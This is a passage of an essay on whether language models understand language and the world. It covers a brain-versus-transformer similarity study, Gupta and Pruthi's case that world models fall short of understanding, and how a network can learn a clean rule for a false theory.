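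Brain activity can't be compared directly with the list of numbers in a model, so Fodor and colleagues compared similarities. For each pair of sentences, they measured how alike the brain's two responses were and how alike the model's two representations were, and checked whether the two measures were correlated. They examined eight transformers and several other kinds of model. One of these, a structured model, sorts words by role, so it compares the person who acts in one sentence with the person who acts in the other. They also had about 500 other people rate how similar the sentences were in meaning.

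The table gives correlations for the 918 pairs that share many words. The transformer figures are averages for five of the eight.

| How the sentence is represented | Match with the brain's language areas | Match with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the word meanings, ignoring order | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers | −0.045 | 0.661 |
| Words sorted by role | 0.070 | 0.683 |

The negative figures mean that a model tended to represent two sentences as similar when the brain responded to them differently. The transformers did better than the model that ignores word order, but they still represented bringing and being brought as too similar.

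The transformers may still be able to tell the cameraman from the director. The structured model relied on GPT-4 to label each word's role, and GPT-4 evidently did this well enough for the structured model to come out ahead. When Fodor and colleagues asked GPT-4 directly to rate how similar the sentences were, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.838, higher than any method in the table. They conclude that a system can behave like a person without representing sentences as a person does.

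Their comparison also has weaknesses. They reduced each sentence to a single list of numbers, usually an average over all its tokens, which may discard information about roles that the model uses when it writes. None of the models was newer than Llama 3. The most serious weakness is that people's own ratings were almost uncorrelated with the brain activity, so a poor match with brain activity does not clearly show a poor grasp of the sentence. Even a perfect measurement would not answer Block's point that a mind may work quite differently from ours.

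### Whether a world model is enough

The AI researcher Andrew Ng concluded from the Othello network that language models build world models, and he felt comfortable saying that they understand the world to some extent. In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) argue that having a world model is not enough for understanding, though they do not deny that AI systems could understand things. They support their argument with three cases from philosophers and scientists.

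In Douglas Hofstadter's example, dominoes that spring back up after falling form a computer that tests whether a number is prime. Someone places 641 dominoes in a row at the entrance and tips the first. Signals run round loops of dominoes that test for divisors, and a particular stretch falls if there is one. With 641, that stretch never falls. The fact that 641 is prime explains this better than a perfect model of the dominoes, which could explain it only by the fact that no neighbouring domino fell either, and so on back to the start.

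Their second case is mathematical proof. Henri Poincaré observed that most people who have checked every step of a proof don't feel they understand it until they also see why the steps come in that order. Gupta and Pruthi illustrate this with Don Zagier's one-sentence proof that every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is a sum of two squares. For the prime 13, the proof uses the positive whole-number solutions (*x*, *y*, *z*) of *x*² + 4*yz* = 13, which are (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). Zagier gives a rule that always pairs off all the solutions except one, so their number is odd. Exchanging *y* and *z* also pairs solutions, but an odd number of solutions can't all have partners, so at least one has *y* equal to *z*. For 13 that solution is (3, 1, 1), which gives 13 = 3² + 2². Anyone can check Zagier's rule, but many mathematicians who have done so still can't see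 where it came from.

The third case is Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, in which electrons can move only in certain orbits and give off light when they jump from one to another. Bohr restricted the orbits because heated gases shine only at certain frequencies, which older physics could not explain. Karl Popper held that someone who can picture the orbits but has never heard of the frequencies does not understand the theory as a solution to a problem.

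In each case, however, Gupta and Pruthi compare a world model of one thing with understanding of another. The first system models dominoes but does not understand a calculation. The second models the steps of a proof but not its strategy, and the third models electrons but lacks the reason for a theory about them. Chen and colleagues' advice to specify the target applies here. A world model of the calculation would include the number's divisors, and could predict what a prime-testing machine made of water pipes would do with 641. A model of Bohr's atom that included the light it emits would already connect the orbits with the frequencies. It would still lack the history of the problem, but that history matters more for understanding Bohr than for understanding hydrogen.

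Gupta and Pruthi anticipate this reply. If a world model may contain states as abstract as "641 is prime", they argue, then any failure to understand can be put down to a missing state, and the theory explains nothing because the understanding is already built into the states. This objection is fair against the general claim that understanding is having a world model, but less fair against claims about a particular network, because researchers can test those. They could train a network to predict the dominoes, look inside it for a direction that separates primes from other numbers, reverse that direction and see whether the network predicts that the other stretch will fall. The search might well fail, as the first search for black and white discs did.

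A label for primes would not be enough either, since a network could attach it to 641 by rote. The label would have to depend on the number's divisors. Gupta and Pruthi are therefore right that what a world model contains matters more than whether a network has one, and Ng moved too quickly from the Othello board to understanding the world. Representing the board still counts as understanding which moves are legal and why.

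### A clean rule for a false theory

Gupta and Pruthi mention in a footnote that the models in people's heads are really models of their theories, which may be out of date. Someone can have a clear and detailed mental model of the sun going round the earth, or of electrons travelling in Bohr's orbits, though neither happens.

The same is true of a rule inside a network. Suppose every answer in the training table for addition modulo 113 had been one too high, so that 55 + 71 made 14. The network receives the answers as arbitrary tokens, so this shift would not make the task harder. The network would learn the same circles and score each answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* + 1 − *c*)). It would still go from memorizing answers to using a rule, and it would repeat the error on every question outside its training data. Nanda and colleagues' evidence for a compact rule would be just as strong.

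Beckmann and Queloz say that the real network meets the requirement of truth because the trigonometric identities it relies on are true. But the network with the shifted answers would rely on the same identities and still get 55 + 71 wrong. One could say that it had correctly learned a different operation, just as one could say that a model with "oxygen" and "nitrogen" exchanged uses a different dialect, but it would still be unsuitable for addition.

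Larger models give no more assurance of understanding. Slocum and colleagues used a probe that mostly classified implanted falsehoods as true. The directions that Lepori and colleagues found reflect what writers think is possible, so a model trained only on the chemistry of 1780 would presumably represent a metal losing its phlogiston as a commonplace event.

Finding the rule makes an error easier to correct, because one can check the rule instead of 12,769 separate answers. But someone still has to check the rule against an actual count, for example by counting out 55 apples and 71 more, taking away 113, and seeing whether 13 or 14 are left.
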